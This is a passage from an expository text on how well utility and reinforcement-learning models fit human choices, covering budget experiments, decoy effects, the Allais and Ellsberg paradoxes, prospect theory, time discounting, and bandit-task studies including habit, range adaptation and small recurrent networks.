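A person can also score highly while choosing badly. A participant who put every point into the blue account in every round would score a perfect 1, because she maximises blue points. But the accounts were equally likely to pay out, so on many lines she would buy the more expensive of two equally valuable kinds of points. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added to each person's data a mirror image of every decision, with the colours swapped. Suppose she takes 50 blue points on a line that also offers 100 red. In the mirror image she takes 50 red points when she could have had 100 blue. Each choice would have cost half as much on the other line, so her score for this pair is 0.5.

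Including the mirror images lowered the average score from 0.881 to 0.733. Requiring people to treat the two colours alike therefore lowered the average more than requiring them to be consistent did. Most theories of choice under risk, including most rivals of expected utility, also require people to treat the colours alike, so switching to one of those rivals would not remove this error.

Shoppers in southern China did somewhat better on a simpler version. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,055 supermarket customers 22 budget lines with eleven options on each. The average score was 0.941, and 28% of the customers never contradicted themselves. Chen and colleagues also compared each customer's choices with shuffled versions that divided the budgets in the same proportions but in a different order. This is a harder comparison than random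 choice because shuffling preserves habits, such as always dividing points fairly evenly. In 77% of cases, the real choices were more consistent than at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

In a second experiment, 302 customers chose between risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. The pass rates on the shuffling test were 86% for risk, 79% for the choices involving a stranger, and 44% for food. The correlations between a person's scores on different tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41, so consistency about risk only moderately predicted consistency about food. In the first experiment, scores had no correlation with the consistency of the same customers' supermarket purchases. A person's noise level in one task therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply elsewhere.

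*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) shows that a person's score on this index can stay high, or even rise, as her preferences become less stable. Suppose a woman spends 90% of her money on tea in one mood and 90% on coffee in another. She has 10 to spend on each of two days, and each drink costs 1 on one day and 2 on the other. If she is in the tea mood when tea is cheap and the coffee mood when coffee is cheap, she buys 9 units of the cheap drink and half a unit of the other each day, and her score is 1. If her moods are reversed, she buys 4.5 units of the expensive drink and 1 of the cheap one each day. Each day's bundle would have cost only 6.5 on the other day, so her score is 0.65. Random choosers would score the same on average in both cases, so comparing her with them would not reveal that her score depends on the timing of her moods.

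For most participants, some utility function fits choices along budget lines far better than chance, though few people's choices fit one exactly. The average waste in these samples was between a twentieth and an eighth of the budget.

### Decoys and changing menus

Budget experiments vary prices but don't test the effect of adding an option that almost nobody wants. A person with a fixed utility function who prefers six dollars to a good pen should still prefer the money when a worse pen is also on offer. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered one group six dollars or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. They offered a second group the same two options and a less attractive pen. In that group, 2% took the worse pen, and the share who took the elegant one rose to 46%.

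Neither softmax choice nor a population of utility maximisers with different tastes can produce this result. Under softmax, adding an option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged, so if 2% take the worse pen, the elegant pen should get 36% of the remaining 98%, or about 35%. In the population of maximisers, everyone who ranks the elegant pen first among three options also ranks it first among two, so adding an option cannot raise its share.

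A ten-point gap between groups of about a hundred people could be due to chance, but many later experiments on other products found the same pattern. The effect is less general than it once seemed. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that decoys worked when people compared numbers, such as quality ratings and prices, but mostly failed when people saw pictures of the options or tried them. A model-builder can account for decoys by including the whole menu in the state, so that "the elegant pen beside a worse one" has its own utility, but this makes the model harder to test, as with the trivial rewards in the previous section.

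Choices between lotteries also depend on the menu. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), about 300 people made 75 choices from menus of lotteries over five rounds. For 26% of them, a utility function that allowed for indifference fitted every choice. Over 70% chose one lottery over another from one menu and did the opposite from a different menu. Only half consistently obeyed the rule that an option chosen from a long menu should remain acceptable when the menu shrinks, which is the rule that decoys break. But 63% satisfied independence, the axiom that most distinguishes expected utility, so more people failed the basic tests of consistency than failed the test specific to expected utility.

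### The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes

The best-known evidence against expected utility comes from questions that researchers designed to break it. The French economist Maurice Allais published the first in 1953. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a version with smaller prizes to 72 people in 1979. In the first question the options were:

| Option | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66, nothing with probability 0.01 |
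| B | 2,400 for certain |

Most people (82%) chose B. In the second question the options were:

| Option | Prizes |
|---|---|
| C | 2,500 with probability 0.33, nothing with probability 0.67 |
| D | 2,400 with probability 0.34, nothing with probability 0.66 |

Here 83% chose C. Set the utility of nothing to zero. If a person prefers B to A, then

$$u(2400)>0.33\,u(2500)+0.66\,u(2400),\quad\text{so}\quad 0.34\,u(2400)>0.33\,u(2500)$$

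If she prefers C to D, then

$$0.33\,u(2500)>0.34\,u(2400)$$

No utility function satisfies both inequalities. The second question changes the first only by replacing a 66% chance of 2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options. The independence axiom implies that a change common to both options should not affect the choice.

Adding randomness to the choice rule does not remove the contradiction. The difference in expected utility between B and A equals the difference between D and C, so under softmax choice with a constant inverse temperature, the share of people who take B should equal the share who take D. In fact, 82% took B and 17% took D.

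A has an average payout of 2,409 and B has one of 2,400, so choosing B, if it is a mistake, costs only 9, or less than half a percent. A test that measures violations in money would count this as a very small violation. The difference was much larger in Allais's own version, which offered 100 million old francs (one million new francs) for certain, against a gamble whose average payout was 39% higher.

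Daniel Ellsberg described a second paradox in 1961, involving unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they think the probability of black is below one third. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that they think it is above one third. People seem to avoid bets whose odds they do not know, and Savage's theory does not allow for this.

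Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, show how the same pattern appears along budget lines. A participant buys three assets, each of which pays out in a different situation. The second situation has a probability of one third, and the first and third share the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. Suppose that in two rounds she buys more of the second asset, whose odds are known, than of a cheaper asset with unknown odds. If the cheaper asset is the first in one round and the third in the other, she would have to believe that both situations have a probability below one third, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to two thirds. These purchases do not contradict utility maximisation as such, because she could not have afforded either round's bundle in the other round. A utility function that penalises unknown odds explains both rounds.

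### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to account for Allais's paradox and several other patterns, and revised it in 1992. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, and they do not weigh probabilities at face value. With the typical parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value of a gain or a loss of $x$ is

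$$v(x)=x^{0.88},\qquad v(-x)=-2.25\,x^{0.88}$$

A loss of 100 hurts 2.25 times as much as a gain of 100 pleases. If we ignore the weighting of probabilities, a person with these values would accept a coin toss that could cost her 100 only if she could win about 250. For gains, the weight of a probability $p$ is

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61}+(1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}$$

People give a 1% chance a weight of 0.055 and a 99% chance a weight of 0.91, so they overweight unlikely outcomes and underweight nearly certain ones.

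These numbers reproduce both of the choices above. Scale the values so that 2,400 has a value of 1 and 2,500 has a value of 1.037. The revised theory gives the best prize its own weight and gives each lower prize the increase in weight that it adds. Option A then has a value of

$$w(0.33)\times 1.037+\left[w(0.99)-w(0.33)\right]\times 1=0.346+0.577\approx 0.92$$

The certain 2,400 has a value of 1, so B has the higher value. In the second question, C has a value of $w(0.33)\times 1.037\approx 0.346$, which is higher than D's value of $w(0.34)\approx 0.339$. An extra one-percentage-point risk of getting nothing matters a lot when the alternative is certain, but hardly at all when the prize is already far from certain.

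The reference point departs further from the standard model than the weights do. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more. They asked another group to imagine receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were therefore choosing between ending with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% took the certain option, and in the second 69% took the gamble. No utility function of final wealth can explain both majorities, though a function of gains and losses can. To recover such a function, an analyst has to know what each person took as her starting point, which can change with how the problem is described.

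Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings on risky choices have replicated well, although some critics suspected they would fail, as many famous findings in psychology have. The original study used 20 choices to draw 13 contrasts with expected utility. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put the same questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. Some effects were weaker than in 1979, but the results replicated for 94% of the questions and 12 of the 13 contrasts, and in some countries all of them replicated.

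The replication shows that people in many places make these choices when they answer these questions. Any theory that predicts the same 13 contrasts would pass this test equally well, so the replication does not show that prospect theory is the right explanation. It also does not measure how often people depart from expected utility in ordinary problems, because Kahneman and Tversky had picked questions on which expected utility theory would fail.

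### How much expected utility misses

Budget lines give a fairer sample because the experimenters draw them at random. In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) used them to test all the axioms of expected utility together, whereas earlier researchers had mostly tested independence alone. Their 168 participants each made 50 choices among three equally likely accounts. They computed three efficiency scores for each person. The first measures how closely the person's choices fit some utility function that rises with the payoffs. The second adds the requirement that the person never prefer a plainly worse distribution of payoffs, and the third requires expected utility. Each added requirement can lower the score but never raise it, so the drops show which requirement a person fails. Someone with scores of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.83 would lose 0.10 through inconsistency, 0.06 by choosing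 plainly worse distributions, and only 0.01 by violating independence.

Most people had roughly this profile. For the vast majority, departures from independence were small compared with departures from consistency, from the rule against choosing plainly worse options, or from both. This limits how much the best-known rivals of expected utility can improve the fit. They relax independence but keep the other requirements, so their scores must lie between the second and third scores. If those two scores are close, even the best of these theories can improve the fit only slightly.

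This result is compatible with the Allais paradox, because a person can violate independence in every question of Allais's type and lose almost no money. Allais's questions are used to measure how many people violate independence when the options are almost equally good or when one option is certain, whereas the efficiency scores measure how much money violations cost over a wide range of problems.

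Alternatives to expected utility improve on it more when people do not know the odds. In the three-asset experiment with unknown probabilities, 154 people made 50 choices each. Some utility function perfectly fitted the choices of 20 people, but expected utility did not perfectly fit anyone's choices. Dembo and colleagues compared expected utility with a model that gives extra weight to the worse of the two uncertain outcomes and a looser one that treats all three situations as equally likely but need not satisfy independence.

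| Model | Share of participants with a score above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 28.6% |
| Extra weight on the worse uncertain outcome | 39.6% |
| Equal probabilities, without independence | 44.8% |
| The better of these two rivals for each person | 50.0% |
| Any utility function that fits the known odds and treats the two uncertain situations alike | 68.2% |

Choosing the better rival for each person raised the average score by 0.038 over expected utility, so it explained about 4% of the budget that had looked like waste. The two rivals did better for similar shares of people, 43% and 45%. On this evidence, no single agent architecture would describe everyone well.

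Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tested how well different models predict people's choices. They gathered choices between pairs of gambles in 9,831 problems, whereas earlier collections of risky choices had covered fewer than 300. (The data set's name, choices13k, suggests a larger number.) They then fitted a sequence of models, each less restricted than the one before.

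To test expected utility, Peterson and colleagues used a neural network to find the best-fitting utility curve of any shape, multiplied the utilities by the stated probabilities, and turned the totals into choice probabilities with a softmax rule. If the theory failed, a poorly chosen curve could therefore not be the reason. To test prospect theory, they used the network to fit a curve for the probabilities as well. A further model could assign each gamble any value based on its own prizes and odds. The least restricted network took both gambles as input together and did not have to assign each a separate value. The researchers then measured how often each model predicted the majority's choice in problems it had not been trained on.

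| Model | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with the best utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with the best curves for value and probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of simple theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network that sees both gambles | 84.81% |

Prospect theory improved on expected utility by less than one percentage point. In terms of squared error, dropping the requirement to multiply value by weight brought a larger gain than moving from expected utility to prospect theory. The largest gain came from letting the two gambles influence each other. The prizes mattered most. A prize of 20 seems to be worth something different beside a gamble with a prize of 100 than beside one with a prize of 25. This is the same kind of departure as the decoy effect, and it is a more basic failure than a violation of independence, because if the value of a gamble depends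 on the one it is paired with, the person has no single ranking of gambles for a utility function to represent.

The unrestricted network predicts choices well but does little to explain them, so Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems on which it did better than prospect theory. In many of these, one gamble was better in every outcome. Others required a choice between a likely loss and high uncertainty. The researchers built a simpler model around these cases. It has two utility curves, one of which treats losses as worse than gains of the same size, and two probability curves, one of which is a straight line. Small networks take both gambles as input and determine the mix of curves. When one gamble is better in every outcome, the model instead predicts a fixed rate of choosing the worse one. The model predicted choices nearly as well as the unrestricted network. Its squared error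 for individual participants was 0.058, about 8% lower than the 0.063 for a standard version of prospect theory.

How far expected utility falls short depends on the baseline. A coin toss would predict the majority's choice 50% of the time, and the best network predicted it 84.81% of the time. Expected utility achieves (81.41 − 50)/(84.81 − 50), or 90%, of the network's improvement over a coin toss, and prospect theory achieves 93%. Expected utility's completeness on the Zurich lotteries was much lower, at 11%, mainly because the baseline there was the average payout instead of a coin toss, although the two measures also count errors differently. A model can get most of its accuracy in predicting choices between gambles from people's preference for larger and more likely payouts. Expected utility with a curved utility function adds little to that, and weighted probabilities and context add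 more.

Part of the context effect may come from inattentive participants. Tobias Thomas, Dominik Straub and colleagues re-examined the choices13k data in 2024 and found that the online participants chose the plainly worse gamble unusually often, as if some were answering at random. When they added such noise to a network trained on laboratory choices, it predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on them. This result weakens the finding that people often choose worse gambles, but it does not show how much of the remaining influence of one gamble on the other would disappear among more careful participants.

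*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method from gambles to games, in which the outcome depends on another player. The researchers collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games that people were playing for the first time. A neural network again predicted the choices more accurately than the leading theories. In games, though, a theory may mispredict a choice because the player had a mistaken belief about the opponent, so the result is weaker evidence about utility.

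### Choices over time

The discount factor in a Markov decision process applies to every step equally. If $\beta$ is the factor for a month, a reward with utility $u$ that arrives in $t$ months has a present value of

$$V=\beta^{t}u$$

Under this rule, which economists call exponential discounting, adding the same delay to two rewards never changes which one a person prefers, because it multiplies both values by the same number. Psychologists who studied how animals and people wait for rewards found that a hyperbola often fits better:

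$$V=\frac{u}{1+kt}$$

A hyperbolic discounter can change her mind because time passes. Let $k$ be 0.25 per month, and let utility be proportional to money. Offered 100 euros now or 120 in a month, she values the later sum at 120/1.25 = 96 and takes the 100. Offered 100 euros in twelve months or 120 in thirteen, she values them at 100/4 = 25 and 120/4.25 ≈ 28, so she plans to wait. A year later the 100 euros are available at once, and she takes them. An exponential discounter would make the same choice in both cases, waiting if her monthly discount factor were above 0.83 and taking the 100 euros if it were below.

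Economists often use a simpler formula, popularized by David Laibson in the 1990s, that has the same effect. It multiplies all future rewards by the same factor, say 0.8, on top of ordinary discounting. Without ordinary discounting, a person choosing between 100 now and 120 later values the 120 at 0.8 × 120 = 96 and takes the 100. When both sums lie in the future, she values them at 80 and 96 and prefers to wait for the larger one.

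The Bellman equation used in reinforcement learning assumes that the agent's future choices will be the ones its present self considers best. A hyperbolic discounter cannot count on that. If she foresees her change of mind, she may pay to lock her money away, and if she does not, she will make plans that she later abandons. Two people with the same rewards and the same $k$ can therefore behave differently, so the analyst must also model what the agent believes about its own future choices.

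Early evidence that discount rates fall with delay came from a 1981 study in which Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20 dollars after a month, 50 after a year and 100 after ten years. If utility is proportional to money, these answers imply continuously compounded discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19% a year, but exponential discounting requires the three rates to be equal. The hyperbola does better but does not fit either, since it requires a single value of $k$ and the answers give 4, 2.3 and 0.6 per year.

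To find out whether people will stick to a choice between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one, an experimenter has to ask them again when the sooner payment is due. Yoram Halevy did this in an experiment published in 2015, and at least half of his participants kept to their earlier choice. About half of those who changed their minds had shown no special preference for immediate payment in the questions they answered on a single day. So people who reverse their plans need not be hyperbolic discounters. Their circumstances may have changed, or they may have chosen somewhat randomly both times.

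Money is also a poor substitute for the rewards in the model. People who receive 100 euros today can save it, and people with savings or credit can spend before a payment arrives. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) therefore compared decisions about money with decisions about when to do tedious work. They found very little inconsistency over time for money but considerably more for work, which participants tended to postpone when the time came to do it. This supports present bias for experiences that people cannot move to another date by borrowing or saving, which matter most for the model.

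Kai Ruggeri and colleagues followed their test of prospect theory with a study of choices over time, published in 2022. They asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between sums of money at different dates, and looked for five known departures from exponential discounting, including present bias and a tendency to discount small sums more steeply than large ones. The departures appeared at similar rates across a very diverse sample, and people on low incomes did not differ significantly from others. But choice patterns varied with a country's economic inequality and financial conditions.

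That last finding has more than one possible explanation. Chen and colleagues cite Mark Dean and Anja Sautmann's argument that financial shocks and tight budgets can affect people's answers in such experiments, so the answers may misrepresent their true time preferences. A tenant whose rent is due tomorrow may take 100 euros now over 120 next month even if she cares about next month as much as today. An analyst who saw her answer but not her bank balance would estimate a monthly discount factor below 0.83, even though her true factor is close to 1.

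## Experiments on learning from rewards

Participants in a learning experiment have to discover the rewards of each option by choosing it, whereas people who choose between lotteries can read the prizes and the odds. The usual design is the bandit task, named after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. A participant picks one of several options, sees how many points she has won, and picks again, often more than a hundred times. The rewards are partly random and may change gradually, so she has to decide when to go back to an option that gave few points before.

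In the standard model, the participant keeps one value $Q(a)$ for each option $a$. Her choice doesn't affect which options she gets next, so the Q-learning rule needs no term for later rewards:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(a)=Q(a)+\alpha\left[r-Q(a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ scales the prediction error in brackets, and softmax choice turns the values into probabilities. Suppose a participant expects 50 points from each of two options, her learning rate is 0.3 and her inverse temperature is 0.1 per point. Her first three trials might go like this:

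| Trial | Probability of choosing A | Choice and payoff | Prediction error | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A pays 80 | +30 | A 59, B 50 |
| 2 | 71% | A pays 40 | −19 | A 53.3, B 50 |
| 3 | 58% | B pays 70 | +20 | A 53.3, B 56 |

On the fourth trial she chooses B with probability 57%. Her value for A is a weighted average of the two payoffs and her first guess: 0.3 × 40 + 0.21 × 80 + 0.49 × 50 = 53.3. Each time she tries A again, every earlier payoff loses 30% of its weight. The model therefore reduces all her experience with an option to a single number.

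Researchers see only the choices and payoffs, so they search for the learning rate and inverse temperature that make the observed choices most probable. With the values above, the three choices have a probability of 0.5 × 0.71 × 0.42, or about 0.15. The usual measure of fit is the average negative log-likelihood per choice, where lower is better. Here it is about 0.64, which corresponds to a typical probability of 53% per choice.

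### Planning in the two-step task

A bandit task can't show whether people plan, because their choices have no effect on what they face next. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a two-step task that separates two kinds of learning. In model-free learning, a reward directly raises the value of the action that came before it. In model-based learning, the person works out the value of each action from what she knows about where it leads.

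In a popular version, the participant first picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. On the planet she makes a second choice, which may yield treasure, and the chances of treasure drift slowly. The informative trials are those on which a ship flies to its less common destination.

Suppose she values both planets and both ships at 0.5. She picks the first ship, which usually flies to the red planet, but this time it lands on the blue one and she finds treasure worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value of the blue planet rises to 0.65. A model-free learner credits the ship she took, so its value also rises to 0.65 and she picks it again. A model-based learner works out the values from the planets:

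$$Q(\text{first ship})=0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.65=0.545$$
$$Q(\text{second ship})=0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.65=0.605$$

She switches to the second ship, because it is the better way to reach the blue planet.

Daw and colleagues found both patterns in their participants' choices. A reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been a usual one, as model-based learning predicts. They therefore fitted a hybrid in which a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 measures how much a person plans:

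$$Q=w\,Q_{\text{model-based}}+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}$$

In the example, the hybrid learner repeats her choice more than half the time unless $w$ exceeds about 0.71. Many later researchers used this weight to compare how much different people plan.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed in 2020 that the weight can be misleading, because the standard analysis can classify a participant as partly model-free when she is planning with a wrong picture of the task. Suppose she always plans but thinks that what she finds after an unusual flight is less informative, so her learning rate is 0.6 after a usual flight and 0.2 after an unusual one. Treasure after a usual flight then puts the ship she took 0.12 ahead of the other, and treasure after an unusual flight puts it 0.04 behind. On average, treasure makes her more likely to take the same ship again, which counts as a sign of model-free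 learning in the standard analysis.

They then rewrote the instructions as a story about magic carpets that gave a reason for every feature of the task. With this story, participants' choices looked almost entirely model-based. This supports the idea that people plan, at least in small problems they understand. But it also means an analyst has to know what a person believes about her environment. If he uses the true transition probabilities and she uses others, he may attribute choices that come from her mistaken belief to habit, or to a reward she doesn't have.

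### Working memory and habit

Even in simple tasks without planning, gradual value learning may explain less than it seems to. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (2025), Anne Collins reanalysed seven data sets covering 594 participants, including children, healthy adults of different ages and people with schizophrenia.

In each block of the task, participants see between two and six pictures, one at a time in mixed order, and have to learn which of three keys is correct for each picture. Each picture appears 10 to 15 times. In six of the data sets, the feedback was always truthful. Participants can keep the answers for two pictures in working memory, the small amount of information that people can hold actively in mind, but they can't do this for six, so they have to rely more on a slower kind of learning.

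Collins looked for evidence of value learning in people's mistakes. Suppose key 2 is correct for a picture, and a participant has pressed key 1 twice and never pressed key 3. If all values start at one third and the learning rate is 0.1, the standard rule lowers the value of key 1 to 0.27. At the inverse temperature of 25 that Collins used, her next mistake should be about five times as likely to be key 3 as key 1.

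With few pictures, participants avoided the mistakes they had made before. With six, this tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that included blocks of that size. In two data sets it reversed late in learning, so that people tended to repeat whichever mistake they had made more often before. General carelessness can't explain the pattern, because enough carelessness to produce it would also have made people learn much worse than they did.

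Collins compared models in which choices come from a mixture of working memory and a slow process:

$$\pi(a|s)=\rho\,\pi_{\text{memory}}(a|s)+(1-\rho)\,\pi_{\text{slow}}(a|s)$$

Working memory learns a correct answer in one trial but soon forgets it, and its weight $\rho$ falls once the number of pictures exceeds its capacity. No version of the model reproduced the mistakes when the slow process was ordinary value learning. Even a version whose slow process ignored negative feedback failed, because working memory still contributed a little with six pictures and steered the simulated participants away from past mistakes. To reproduce the mistakes, the slow process had to push the simulated participants back towards them.

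The best-fitting slow process strengthens the link between a picture and a key every time the person presses that key, whether or not it was correct:

$$H_{\text{new}}(s,a)=H(s,a)+\alpha\left[1-H(s,a)\right]$$

In the example, two wrong presses strengthen the habit of pressing key 1 from 0.33 to 0.46. On its own, this habit would make key 1 about 24 times as likely as key 3. Working memory makes key 1 less likely, and with many pictures the two effects can roughly cancel out. In the fitted model, both processes may learn more slowly after mistakes, which weakens the habit's effect without reversing it. The model combining habit and working memory fitted best in all six data sets with truthful feedback. A similar model fitted best in the seventh, in which 34 participants received misleading feedback on 8% or 23% of trials.

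A person with only the habit process would learn nothing useful, because she would just repeat her past choices. In a simulated bandit task with two options, Collins found that such an agent performed at chance. But when a crude working memory made half of the choices, the agent picked the better option more often. The habit process then strengthened the tendency to choose that option, and the resulting policy looked much like that of a value learner. Habit strength and learned value therefore rise together in most two-option tasks, so researchers who fit only the standard model will infer value learning whether or not it occurred.

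The preprint, *RL or not RL?*, concluded that people learned with "no RL-like value-based incremental learning". In the published abstract, Collins makes the narrower claim that neither of the two processes is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on its own. This is easier to defend, because a model with working memory, habit and value learning still reproduced the pattern of mistakes, though it fitted worse than the one without value learning. Collins doesn't rule that model out. She also accepts that an untested form of value learning might explain the data, and that other tasks may rely more on value learning.

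If she is right, an analyst who treats a habit as a value will overestimate how much people want the things they have often done. A woman who always took the bus because she had no car may keep taking it after she buys one. How often she takes the bus then partly reflects her past circumstances.

### Memory beyond a running average

Collins compared models that she had written by hand, so a better version of the standard model might have won. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues used a neural network to search for the best version. They collected 617,871 choices from 862 people in a bandit task with four options. Each block had 150 trials, payoffs ranged from about 1 to 100 points, and the average payoff of each option drifted separately. They tested every model on people whose data hadn't been used to fit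 it.

The researchers began with the strongest hand-built model they could find. It used the standard update rule, let the values of unchosen options drift back to their starting point, and allowed for a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They then replaced its equations with neural networks, first keeping its structure and then relaxing it in steps.

| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
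| Best hand-built model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with any update rule | 60.8% |
| Updates may depend on the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Updates may depend on a separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | 68.3% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. If guessing is taken as the naive rule and the unrestricted network as the best achievable one, the hand-built model has a completeness of (60.6 − 25)/(68.3 − 25), or 82%, which is respectable for a model with six free parameters.

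The network in the second row could have learned any update rule that used only the old value and the new reward, and it learned one close to the standard linear rule. This shows that the hand-built model fell short because it lacked information, not because of its update rule. A running average of an option's payoffs leaves out how the payoffs changed and how the other options were doing.

The difference is clearest when rewards are rising or falling. Suppose two options start at a value of 50 and the learning rate is 0.3. One pays 40 and then 60, which brings its value to 50.9. The other pays 80 and then 60, which brings its value to 59.3. The standard model therefore makes a participant more likely to stay with the option that has got worse. People were instead more likely to stay with the one that had improved, as if they expected the improvement to continue. They also chose the same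 option for longer stretches than the standard model predicted, and went through all four options in a row about twice as often as it predicted.

In the winning model, a person's memory of past rewards and choices is separate from the values that drive the next choice. Eckstein and colleagues found that, in the trained networks, an option's new value didn't depend on its old one. The model turned the latest payoff directly into a value along an S-shaped curve, and the memory changed the curve's position and steepness. A payoff of 60 therefore produced a lower value early in a block than later on, which may encourage people to explore first and settle down afterwards. The steepness of the curve also predicted how quickly participants responded, although the researchers had fitted the model only to choices.

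This finding supports Collins on one point, since neither winning model contains a value that people revise little by little. In its place, Collins's model has a slow process that ignores rewards, while in the model of Eckstein and colleagues every reward immediately affects the value of the chosen option. Both models may be right about their own tasks, since people try to give correct answers in one task and to get larger payoffs in the other.

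Eckstein and colleagues fitted each model to the whole group at once, which limits the comparison. A flexible network can use someone's early choices to identify what kind of participant she is and adjust its later predictions. Part of its advantage over the standard model may therefore come from detecting differences between people. The researchers accept that this may contribute, but their further analyses indicate that it can't explain their main results.

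The experiment is evidence against a particular way of remembering rewards, but it doesn't show that participants wanted anything other than points. In the winning model, a higher payoff still raises the value of a choice, which makes that choice more likely. An agent with a richer memory can still have a simple reward function.

### The same payoff in different company

The increase from 60.8% to 65.4% in the table came from letting the value of one option depend on the others. Stefano Palminteri, Sophie Bavard and their colleagues have studied this dependence directly. In a 2021 study by Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Palminteri, participants learned about options in fixed pairs and later chose between options from different pairs.

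| Option | Learned in | Chance of winning | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10-point pair | 75% | 7.5 |
| B | 10-point pair | 25% | 2.5 |
| C | 1-point pair | 75% | 0.75 |
| D | 1-point pair | 25% | 0.25 |

When participants later had to choose between B and C, they tended to choose C, even though it pays less than a third as much as B on average. C had been the better option in its pair and B the worse one in its own.

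Bavard and colleagues explain this by range adaptation. People judge a payoff by where it lies between the lowest and highest payoffs in its context:

$$r_{\text{relative}}=\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

Rescaling turns both 10 points in the first pair and 1 point in the second into a relative reward of 1, so B has a learned value of 0.25 and C has one of 0.75. This makes small differences within each pair easier to learn, and it causes mistakes only when people carry the values over to new choices. Surprisingly, the theory also predicts that these mistakes should grow when the task is easier to learn, and the eight experiments in the 2021 paper confirmed this.

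The finding is the learning counterpart of the decoy effect, but it is more troublesome for an analyst because the relevant context is in the past. Someone who sees only the choice between B and C can't tell that the person learned the values of B and C alongside different options, and may conclude that the person prefers fewer points.

Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins replied in 2023 that people may be learning from a different reward than the one the experimenter displays. On their account, a participant sets herself the goal of picking the better option, and reaching that goal is rewarding in itself. In a simplified version of their model, the subjective reward is

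$$r=\omega\,g+(1-\omega)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the payoff as a share of the 10-point maximum, $g$ is 1 if she got the best outcome available in that pair and 0 otherwise, and $\omega$ is how much she cares about the goal. B has an average reward of 0.25 whatever $\omega$ is. C has an average reward of $0.75\,\omega+0.075\,(1-\omega)$, which exceeds 0.25 once $\omega$ is above about 0.26, so even a fairly modest wish to succeed makes C more attractive. In seven studies, Molinaro and Collins found that a model of this kind explained the choices at least as well as range adaptation did.

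A result from one of Collins's seven data sets fits this view. Thirty participants tried to win points in half of the blocks and to avoid losing points in the other half. Their behaviour didn't differ between the two, and separate parameters for losses didn't improve the model's fit. Under prospect theory, losses should matter more than gains. Perhaps the participants cared mainly about being correct, but the stakes may also have been too small for losses to matter.

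The reply preserves the reinforcement-learning agent but makes the reward function harder to find. If rewards depend on goals people adopt for the occasion, the analyst has to discover those goals. Adding a new goal whenever a model failed would explain nothing, just as redescribing the outcomes after every violation of an axiom would explain nothing. Molinaro and Collins avoid this by specifying the goal in advance and using the same kind of signal across studies, so their model could have fitted worse than its rival.

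### Very small networks

Large neural networks predict choices well, but it is hard to see how they do it. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, therefore asked how small a network can be and still predict well. A recurrent network carries one number per unit from one trial to the next and updates these numbers after every choice and reward. The standard model of a bandit task with four options also carries numbers, one value per option, so the two kinds of model can be compared with equal memory.

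In data from monkeys, rats and mice doing simple tasks with two actions, networks with one to four units predicted the animals' choices better than more than 30 classical models, and larger networks did no better. The three human data sets covered 1,010 people in a task whose best option changed without warning, 918 in a bandit task with four options, and 1,961 in the original two-step task. The best networks for these data had between 5 and 20 units, but even networks with two to four units beat every classical model that carried the same number of values.

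A small network has many more free parameters than a classical model (40 to 80 for one or two units, against 2 to 10), so it needs more data. When trained on a single subject's data, a network overtook the classical models only after 500 to 3,000 trials, but the human participants had completed only 150 to 200 each. Ji-An and colleagues solved this by first training a large network on everyone's data, then training a small one for each person to reproduce the large network's predictions for that person. To check that the small networks' advantage didn't come from flexibility alone, they also simulated agents that followed a classical model. The small networks predicted these agents' behaviour only as well as that model did.

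The small networks also show where the classical models go wrong. Suppose a network carries just one number $L$, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first of two actions. Under a rule with a constant learning rate, $L$ always moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a target that depends on the last choice and reward:

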